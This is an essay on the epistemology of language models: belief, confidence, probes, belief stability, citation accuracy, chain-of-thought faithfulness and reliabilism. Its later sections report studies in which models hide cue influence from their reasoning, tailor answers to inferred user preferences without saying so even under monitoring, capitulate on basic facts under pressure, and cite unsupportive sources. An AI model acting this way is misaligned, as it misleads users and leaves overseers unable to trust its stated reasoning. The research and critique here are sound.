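The virtue definition had the most support overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it, followed by the justified definition with 47% and 57%. Among philosophers, 49% rejected true belief as a definition, while 52% of computer scientists accepted it. However, the survey's wording left out the closure conditions, so respondents judged plain true belief rather than belief⁺. Sixty percent of philosophers also rejected the predictive definition, although Fierro and colleagues consider it the closest to how researchers test models. They suspect the word "useful"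 in their wording put some people off.

Nearly half of the philosophers thus accepted a definition under which Llama-3 knew about the platypus, yet only 11% said that LLMs know anything. These answers are consistent if the philosophers doubt that a generated rationale is a justification, or that a network's high confidence is belief. The survey had no question about which of these they doubted.

### Is a model's confidence really confidence?

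If belief is high confidence, we have to say what a model's confidence is before we can say whether it believes something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street ask whether researchers mean "confidence" literally when they attribute it to models, whether models have it, and whether the usual measurements would detect it.

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model generally mean it literally. A researcher who reports that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* might mean only that some token has a probability of 0.75, but the report is about a film, not about which word comes next. Or the researcher might mean that the system can produce useful error estimates, however it produces them. Against this second reading, Keeling and Street cite researchers who want models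 to be honest about their internal states, and who worry that a model could look well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry only makes sense if there is a real state that the figures could misreport. The argument is convincing about the researchers they cite, but an engineer who needs error estimates for a product has no reason to care whether such a state exists.

The case that language models have degrees of confidence is an inference to the best explanation. Models can navigate a simulated space by text commands and then describe it. This may be because they have degrees of confidence about the space, or because they have picked up statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Better evidence comes from *probes*, separate programs that read a network's internal activity while it processes a sentence and predict whether the sentence is true.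 Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information need not be belief, since a probe could work just as well by picking up desires that happened to line up with the truth. They add that a true-or-false marker is not a *degree* of confidence. They conclude that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that this is unproven.

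They are more sceptical about the measurements. Asking the model for a figure gives a random draw from the figures it might have produced. Asking many times and counting the answers avoids that problem, but the counts depend on a setting called *temperature*, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible token $k$ a score $x_k$, and the temperature $T$ controls how the scores become probabilities:

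$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and answers "yes" 75% of the time at temperature $T=1$. For the same network and question, the figure rises to 90% at $T=0.5$ and falls to about 63% at $T=2$. If the model has a degree of confidence in its answer, changing the temperature presumably doesn't alter it. Keeling and Street suggest fixing the temperature at its training value, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal confidence.

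The remaining technique is to measure a model's confidence directly from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed the film and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "absolutely" 0.1, "no" 0.2, "perhaps" 0.1 and irrelevant tokens 0.1. Its confidence is 0.5 if only "yes" counts, 0.6 if all affirmative words count, and 0.75 if the evaluator divides the affirmative share by the total for affirmative and negative words. The last figure excludes "perhaps", which is a sensible answer, and there is no obvious way to convert a 0.1 probability of "perhaps" into a degree of belief. The probabilities also change when the question is reworded.

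Some of these objections are more serious than others. Random variation affects human reports too, and averaging deals with it. The figures depend on temperature, so evaluators need a convention for setting it, as they do for settings on many instruments. Rewording is a more serious problem, because a belief about a film should be the same whether the question begins "Did Fincher direct" or "Is it true that Fincher directed". If the figures differ a lot between wordings, it is doubtful that they measure one attitude to one claim.

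### Looking for belief inside the network

Some philosophers think it is misguided to look for beliefs about the world in language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models are trained throughout to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model might have beliefs about which words tend to follow "Sydney Harbour Bridge" but none about the bridge.

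Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that arguments of this type confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth about predators and food helped them achieve it. Likewise, a network may predict text about bridges more easily if it represents facts about bridges. This reply rebuts an argument that models lack beliefs but does not show that they have any, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that they have none.

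*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective. A state that represents what people usually write about mirrors and bad luck is correct if it matches what they write, even when what they write is false, so it would be a representation but not a belief about mirrors. The paper also describes the easiest argument that models have beliefs: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. This argument does not help much, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt that models know this.

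Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the state should mostly match the truth.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
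- *Use*: the state should help to determine what the model outputs.

Researchers look inside the network for states that might count as beliefs because a model's behaviour is a poor guide to them. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, and no one can examine or change a brain that completely.

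Past failures show why one criterion is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, and the probes classified true and false sentences well. However, the test sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. This drop shows that the probes had not learned to detect truth.

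A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent believer should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one. A method built on this idea also failed with negations. Coherence can't single out truth, because too many other properties are coherent in the same way, such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to check online". Accuracy can't separate these properties from truth either, because they nearly always agree with it on the settled questions available for training.

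A probe that passes the accuracy test on capital cities may be detecting whether a statement is widely accepted rather than whether it is true. The two differ on contested questions, where the accuracy test is unavailable because there are no agreed answers. This limits what an evaluator can currently learn from a probe, and the difference will matter most on the questions where people would most like a model's own view. The *use* criterion may help, because a researcher can alter the state that the probe reads and see whether the output changes. A change would show that the state influences the output, but a state that represents "widely accepted" could also do that.

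### How firmly does a model hold a belief?

A language model can be equally confident in two claims but abandon one more easily than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo seems more fragile than its belief about Paris.

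They adapt an idea from Hannes Leitgeb, who proposed that a belief should remain probable when a person takes into account anything else that they do not disbelieve. The *graded stability* of a belief $P$ is the share of such other statements $x$ that leave it above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

Suppose there are 200 other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve. If its belief about Oslo stays above the threshold given 176 of them, the stability is 0.88.

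To obtain the probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify sentences as true, false or neither. The "neither" sentences were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. They counted a sentence as a belief if the probe's most probable class was "true", and as not disbelieved if it was "true" or "neither". They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs, which could be as low as a third because there were three classes. They then ran the probe on a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$" for each pair of statements.

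Dies and colleagues tested twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), released between February 2024 and March 2025. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Confidence in a statement predicted only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, so stability measures more than confidence. Models also tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable for their level of confidence, with modest correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers note that this agreement could come from the shared test statements and probing method instead of the models.

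They also checked whether the measure predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar confidence but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagrees might. The probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were small, at one to three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely below zero in one. Movement includes increases in the probability of the original answer, so a large movement does not mean that the model changed its answer.

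A low score may not reveal a conflict between beliefs like the one in the Oslo example. Whether Surat is in India has no bearing on where most other cities are, let alone Norminsk. A good reasoner's confidence would not change on hearing such unrelated statements, so all of its firm beliefs should score close to 1. A lower score may mean that irrelevant text disturbs the network or the probe, which would be useful to know but is a different weakness from having conflicting beliefs. Dies and colleagues also warn against treating stability as a goal, because a false belief that no evidence can shift is perfectly stable.

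Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put larger commercial models under much heavier pressure. They picked five claims that people treat as more or less fixed: that the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns of conversation, a user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model has no real knowledge, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never offered evidence against the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment.

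In the first experiments, all eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. The eight successors tested in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade. Some resisted the appeals to friendship, but they remained vulnerable to sceptical arguments. Typically they conceded that their confidence was only a statistical product of training, then applied this to the claim in question and withdrew the claim.

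Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims did not function as core beliefs under the conditions of the test, and they leave open whether models have beliefs at all. Their scoring was strict. Each model had five conversations about each claim, and a turn counted as a failure if the model lapsed at that turn in any of the five. The results therefore show that a determined user can get a model to withdraw "2 + 2 = 4", but not how often this happens. The study also had no human comparison group. A student in a philosophy seminar may well agree that nobody can be certain of arithmetic and still rely on it afterwards. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but they could not exclude answers in which a model was playing along without saying so. A statement extracted late in a long argument is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes.

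### Is talk of machine belief a category mistake?

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that ascribing human-like knowledge to language models is a category mistake. Such a mistake ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to Tuesday. They write that belief is a mental state that only humans and some animals have, and that justification requires rational grounds. A model that sets out its reasoning describes how it reached an answer but does not show that the answer is right. Its outputs follow patterns in text, and it has no direct contact with the world that would make them answerable to the facts. They propose calling both a model's outputs and the correlations inside it *knowledgeS* (the S stands for "simulated").

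Krzanowski and Lipińska object that all five definitions in *Defining Knowledge* rest on digital inputs or a system's behaviour, and that Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria concern internal functioning, which is not the same as having reasons.

Much of this follows from how they define the words. If belief is by definition a state of humans and animals, no discovery about networks could count as evidence that they have beliefs. Yet they also allow that future AI systems might meet the traditional standard for knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with calling it a category mistake to say that a model knows something, because a category mistake, such as saying that Tuesday has a colour, can't become true later. If some program could know things, then the claim that a current program knows something is an ordinary one that may be false, and probes and stability tests are relevant to it. Their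 objection that models lack truth is also misplaced, because the traditional definition requires the claim to be true, not the speaker. They set reliabilism aside as beyond their scope, while noting that it would make knowledge in machines possible.

They have a stronger case when they ask what an adapted definition of knowledge would accomplish. Herrmann and Levinstein answer this question for belief with the example of a company that uses a model to interview job candidates. The model might recommend a candidate because of race or gender while citing experience, and only an examination of its internal states could reveal this. The benefit is less obvious for knowledge. Instead of reporting that a model "j-knows" a fact, an evaluator could report its accuracy and the quality of its rationale separately and lose no information. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*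 argues that generating text is not itself a form of judgment, and warns that persuasive outputs shift the work of evaluation to users while making it easier to skip. Telling users that a model "knows" something probably makes this problem worse.

*The Polite Liar* avoids most of the dispute by assessing outputs as knowledge claims without attributing mental states to the model. In an example from October 2024, a model said the time in Tokyo was 3:47 PM, then withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. An evaluator can call the first answer unjustified just by knowing that nothing in the system could supply the time. Krzanowski and Lipińska could accept that verdict, and so could someone who thinks the model believed what it wrote.

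Neither the scores for truth nor the functional view can distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose a model states a false span for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. To show that the model was dishonest, an evaluator would need evidence that it internally represented the figure as false at the time. A probe could supply that evidence only if it tracked what the model takes to be true rather than just what is widely accepted.

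## Do the sources and reasoning a model gives justify its answer?

Most users can't examine a model's internal states, but they can read the links and reasoning that come with an answer. A link may be broken or lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and an argument may fail to establish its conclusion. Even when the page supports the claim or the argument is valid, the model may not have used it to produce the answer.

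### Having a reason and believing for that reason

The *basing relation* is the relation between a belief and the reasons a person holds it for. Ingrid had excellent evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but she based her belief on a black cat instead. Philosophers say that she has *propositional* justification, because her evidence supports the claim, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because that evidence is not why she believes it.

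We can test whether a belief rests on a particular reason by asking whether the person would still hold it without that reason, but this test can mislead. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 = 56, and also adds up seven eights, would give the same answer without the addition, but the addition may still be part of why they believe it.

A cited page or a piece of reasoning is *faithful* if it helped to produce the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them with their task, such as deciding when to rely on the model. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and may then lead people to trust the model more than they should. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for unfaithful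 citations, where a model answers from what it learned in training and attaches a page that happens to agree.

### Does the cited page exist, and does it support the claim?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the links in the output of ten commercial systems worked. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, so they counted an address as invented only if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of all links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links counted as invented.

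Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. It gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them counted as invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research system. Rao and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because the archive has not saved every page and a real page that it missed would count as invented.

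Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of a sample of these turned out to be live.

Whether a working page supports the claim is harder to score. Researchers mostly use two measures, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to ALCE, a benchmark from 2023:

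$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their cited pages support}}{\text{claims that need a source}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge makes four claims. The first has two links, one of which supports it. The second has one link, which supports it. The third has two links that don't support it, and the fourth has none. Two of the four claims are supported, so recall is 50%. Two of the five links support their claims, so precision is 40%. If the evaluator ignores the claim without a link, recall rises to 67%.

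*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a citation if the passage supports *some* key points of the statement, so a page that gives the bridge's opening date could pass as a source for a sentence that gives that date and the wrong span. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures both citation accuracy and citation thoroughness, which is the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer contains. In its worked example, four of the answer's seven citations are accurate and ten accurate ones were possible, so accuracy is 57% and thoroughness is 40%.

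Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied three increasingly strict checks to reports by 14 models. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. It then tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

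| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks that a link opens and glances at the page's title would therefore miss most of the failures. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones from the same developer. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 below Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.7% versus 51.8%).

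The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports a claim, so a true claim scores zero if the page doesn't contain it. Their method may also understate support, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without its own citation, even those the citation wasn't meant to cover. They report using 130 queries, but the models' success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 queries per model better than 130. These problems probably don't explain the large gap between the second and third columns, but they could explain small differences between models.

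Models' claims were less well supported when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It traces citation errors in systems where several models pass information along, and finds that most of the models introduce many errors, except those that summarise a single document. Changes based on this diagnosis raised recall by only about 5 percentage points.

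### Does the argument support the conclusion?

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose a model argues that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 because the Great Depression began in 1929 and large bridges take three years to build. The date is right, but the premises don't establish it. Models can also take the right action and explain it wrongly, which raises the question of whether they were right by luck. To assess an argument, a reader has to check whether the premises are acceptable and whether each step follows. This is difficult if the text doesn't make clear which statements are premises and where they came from.

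Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, tried to train models to write arguments that identify their sources of knowledge. The format comes from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic whose central text, by Gangesa, dates from about 1325. Its four sources of knowledge, or *pramanas*, are perception, inference, comparison and testimony. For logic puzzles, Sathish limits perception to facts stated in the puzzle and uses inference for deductions from them, comparison for similar puzzles, and testimony for general rules of logic. In the Nyaya tradition, testimony is the word of a trustworthy speaker, which is closer to what a citation provides.

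Take a puzzle in which Alice, Bob and Carol each own one of three pets, a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice doesn't own the cat, and Bob owns the dog. The model has to say what is in doubt, list its sources of knowledge, and then argue for each step in five parts:

1. The thesis: Bob has the dog.
2. The reason: the puzzle states it.
3. A general rule with an example: wherever a puzzle assigns a thing to a person, that person has it, as when "John sits in seat 5" puts John in seat 5.
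4. The application: this puzzle assigns the dog to Bob.
5. The conclusion: therefore, Bob has the dog.

The model must then assume the opposite of its conclusion and look for a contradiction, check its argument for five kinds of fallacy, and mark the answer as either established or a hypothesis. The third part is the most useful to a reader because it states the rule that connects the reason to the conclusion, which ordinary explanations often leave out.

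Sathish trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 20 examples and one with 8 billion on 55, then tested each on ten problems. Each model produced the complete format on only four. *Pramana* reports that the larger model answered all ten correctly, but the paper's breakdown by type of problem adds up to four correct answers out of ten. The published 95% confidence interval, from 0.51 to 1, matches the Wilson formula's result for four successes in four attempts. For ten in ten, the interval would start at about 0.72. The reported 100% therefore probably covers only the four answers in the complete format.

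In a separate comparison, the larger model got 40% right both before and after training, though the test cut its answers short. Sathish planned to have a language model grade each phase and a logic program check the deductions, but ran neither check. So the experiment shows that small models can sometimes learn the format, but it gives no good evidence that the format makes answers more accurate or that the arguments are sound. The format also uses about 3,200 tokens per solution, compared with roughly 300 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

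A program could check some of the labels, for instance by searching the puzzle for each fact labelled as perception. A match would confirm the premise but would not show that the model used it to reach the answer.

### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Many models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two experiments from 2023 that shaped later work on whether these steps are faithful. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. Turpin and colleagues added cues to the question, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that the cues influenced the answers but the reasoning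 did not mention them.

If a model gives the same answer when half its reasoning is missing, it probably didn't need the missing half. But it may have had two routes to the answer, like the person who both remembers and adds up seven eights, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was idle. The cue experiment avoids this problem by looking for an influence that the reasoning leaves out. In Young's version, it has four steps:

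1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to one of the wrong options, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the cued option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which a model acknowledges the cue, out of those in which the cue changed its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of cue and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions. Five kinds of text cue changed 10,276 answers to the cued option. Young used a language model to check these cases for acknowledgements, and it found them in 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9%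 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement.

Young also used a second method, in which a keyword search accepted any mention of the cue and three language models judged the cases where it found none. Its overall rate was 82.6%, and the two methods differed sharply on some cues:

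| What the cue says | Single judge | Keyword search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question marks it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key lists it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A chain of thought may mention the professor, appear to work out the answer independently, and arrive at the professor's wrong option. It passes a keyword search but misrepresents why the model chose that option. The professor cue therefore seems to be acknowledged nearly always if any mention counts, but only a little over half the time if the reasoning must depend on the cue.

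An answer can also switch to the cued option by chance. Young's sixth cue, which only reordered the options, changed 186 answers, so chance cannot explain most of the 10,276 switches. It could explain a noticeable share of the 650 answers that followed the cue about an earlier conversation. When an answer switched by chance, the cue had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the final answer usually don't learn about the cue. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

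Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate. In tests of 11 models in December 2025, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials when they weren't instructed to. This figure isn't comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the cue and so had no influence to report. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission, but the original question was still in the conversation, so the models could have found the hint by processing the question again.

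An instruction to report any hints brought the rate to 100%, but it also produced reports of hints for 68.2% of questions that contained none and lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Some of the false reports may be detector errors, because the detector searched for words such as "hint" and would presumably have counted a sentence saying that there was no hint.

In ordinary use, a model is rarely influenced by a note about the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them evidence of what a user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the user's political leaning appears either in the user's message or in material that a tool returns, such as emails. The leaning is either summarised or left for the model to infer.

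They then asked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the preference. If a share $F$ of answers follow the preference, and the reasoning states the decision in a share $V$ of those, the share of undisclosed tailoring is

$$U=F(1-V)$$

With $F=0.5$ and $V=0.2$, for example, 40% of all answers follow the preference without that decision appearing in the reasoning. In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

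Each question had only two sides, so some answers would match the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, but that cannot remove it entirely. They also point out that a model's stated decision to tailor its answer doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the answer. Still, the pattern held for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which are among the newest models in any of these experiments. None of the experiments on reasoning covers a closed model released in 2026.

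Cue experiments may also make reasoning look less faithful than it is on hard problems, because a model that has been given an answer doesn't need to work one out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directly whether a model uses its written reasoning by inserting an error into the chain and checking whether it affects what follows.

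### Can an argument justify an answer that it did not produce?

If the stated reasons had no part in producing an answer, they seem unable to justify it. The model's answer is then like Ingrid's belief about the neighbourhood, which wasn't based on the good evidence available. This is right about how the model reached its answer, but the reader may still be justified in believing it, because the reader can base that belief on the argument even if the model didn't.

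Suppose a model guesses that 2,021 is not prime and then adds that 43 × 47 = 2,021. A reader who does the multiplication knows that the number isn't prime without relying on the model's guess. Similarly, a reader who finds the bridge's opening date on a reliable page has good reason to believe it, whether or not the model used that page.

This reply works for the multiplication because the argument is deductive. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, no further information can undo the conclusion. Further information can undo most advice. Suppose a model recommends a medicine because an email showed that the user preferred it. The answer accurately cites three favourable trials but leaves out two unfavourable ones. It could score perfectly on citation recall and precision, yet the evidence as a whole may not support the recommendation. The reader can check the cited trials but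 can't easily tell that others are missing. If the reasoning had disclosed the role of the email, the reader would have had a reason to search further. This is why the results of Gema and colleagues are worrying, even if each argument looks sound.

Faithfulness also matters to people who want to predict a model's other answers. An auditor may find that a model gives a good financial reason for every loan application it rejects. But if the model based its decisions on applicants' postcodes, the auditor can't use those reasons to predict which applicants it will reject next.

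The reply helps only readers who check the argument themselves. Someone who finds an argument convincing without following its steps is still relying on the model that wrote it. They could ask a second model to check it, but they would then need a reason to trust that model's verdict.

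## Is a reliable system enough to justify its outputs?

Someone who accepts a model's answer without checking its argument or links may still have a good reason to believe it, namely that the system is usually right about such things. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified on this basis. To apply their theory to a language model, we have to say what counts as evidence of its reliability and which of its many success rates matters for the answer at hand.

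### From mental processes to algorithms

Goldman's 1979 theory counts vision as reliable if the beliefs it produces are mostly true, because vision does not start from beliefs. Reasoning does, so, like memory, it must be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths from true inputs, and the beliefs it starts from must be justified. Goldman adds that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have stopped them from forming it.

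These conditions carry over fairly well. When a model summarises a brochure, we can require only that the summary be true if the brochure is. An evaluator who compares summaries with the supplied text measures this conditional reliability. The condition about alternatives applies to the reader. A reader who could have opened a link in five seconds, and would then have dropped a belief formed from the output, may not be justified in holding it even if the system is usually right.

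Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations. They start from Paul Humphreys's definition of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them. Language models are essentially opaque. A network that uses 70 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce it, and a person checking one operation a second would need more than 4,000 years. If justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in relying on a large simulation or a language model. Durán and Formanek therefore look for grounds outside the computation, in checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive small changes, the past successes and failures of the methods,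 and expert knowledge.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this theory, *computational reliabilism*, to algorithms in general. On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. To make an algorithm reliable, its makers must specify, code and maintain it using *reliability indicators*, which include formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and research practice.

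The "only if" is too strong, because a reader who checks a model's argument, as with 43 × 47, does not need the model to be reliable. The definition works better for people who have only the output to go on. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also states the "if" more cautiously. It says that reliability gives a person *defeasible* reasons, which new information can overturn, to use outputs in action and further deliberation.

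Durán takes reliability to be a *propensity*, meaning how often the algorithm would be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they ever come up. He contrasts this with reliability as a past success rate, a view he ascribes to Goldman, although Goldman's article left the choice open. The difference matters for a newly released model, which has no track record but already has a propensity to give true or false answers, though its users don't yet know what that propensity is.

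### An accurate classifier that nobody should believe

Durán does not think that high accuracy is enough to justify a system's outputs. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it scored 0.954 out of 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified by this network's output in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about either.

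He describes the score as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but it is the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the "criminal" set above a random one from the other set. His argument does not depend on the exact figure.

The example is a problem for Durán's own definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that is right most of the time, this network is reliable. Durán could treat the indicators as evidence about reliability. "Criminal" here meant wanted or convicted, and the network may have picked up on how the two sets of photographs were made. Without a theory linking faces to crime, there is little reason to expect the score to hold for other photographs, and Durán doubts that it would hold on a larger and more varied set. Alternatively, he could make the indicators part of the definition of reliability. But then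 an algorithm that was right 99% of the time would count as unreliable if its makers had worked carelessly, and the theory would no longer be about producing truths.

Treating the indicators as evidence seems better. It also fits the claim in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) that the reliability of a process is logically distinct from anyone's knowledge of that reliability. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) says that people have used computational reliabilism to get around opacity, to justify beliefs about the reliability of computational processes and their results, and to reassure us that trust in them is possible. One of these tasks can be done without the others. On Goldman's theory, a reliable system might justify a belief in its output before anyone has evidence that the system is reliable.

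Another of Durán's cases shows that a statistically accurate output can still mislead. A network that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia rated people with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the hospital records because it reflected the different care that these patients receive. A doctor who concluded from it that they needed less care could endanger them, and might also make the prediction false. The reliability of such a system therefore depends on how its users act on its output.

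### What the indicators would be for a language model

Durán sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and the social process by which a community accepts or rejects results. The table applies them to a language model. Its last column concerns a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters and training data private and often updates the model.

| Indicator | What it would be for a language model | What outsiders lack if the model is closed and changes often |
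|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics and validation | The share of true answers to new questions with good references | Results for the current version, and a way to check whether the test questions were in the training text |
| Formal methods and design records | Proofs about the surrounding software; records of the training text and later adjustments | Nearly everything the developer does not publish |
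| History of successes and failures | Errors in real use, together with the number of uses | The number of uses, and often which version made the error |
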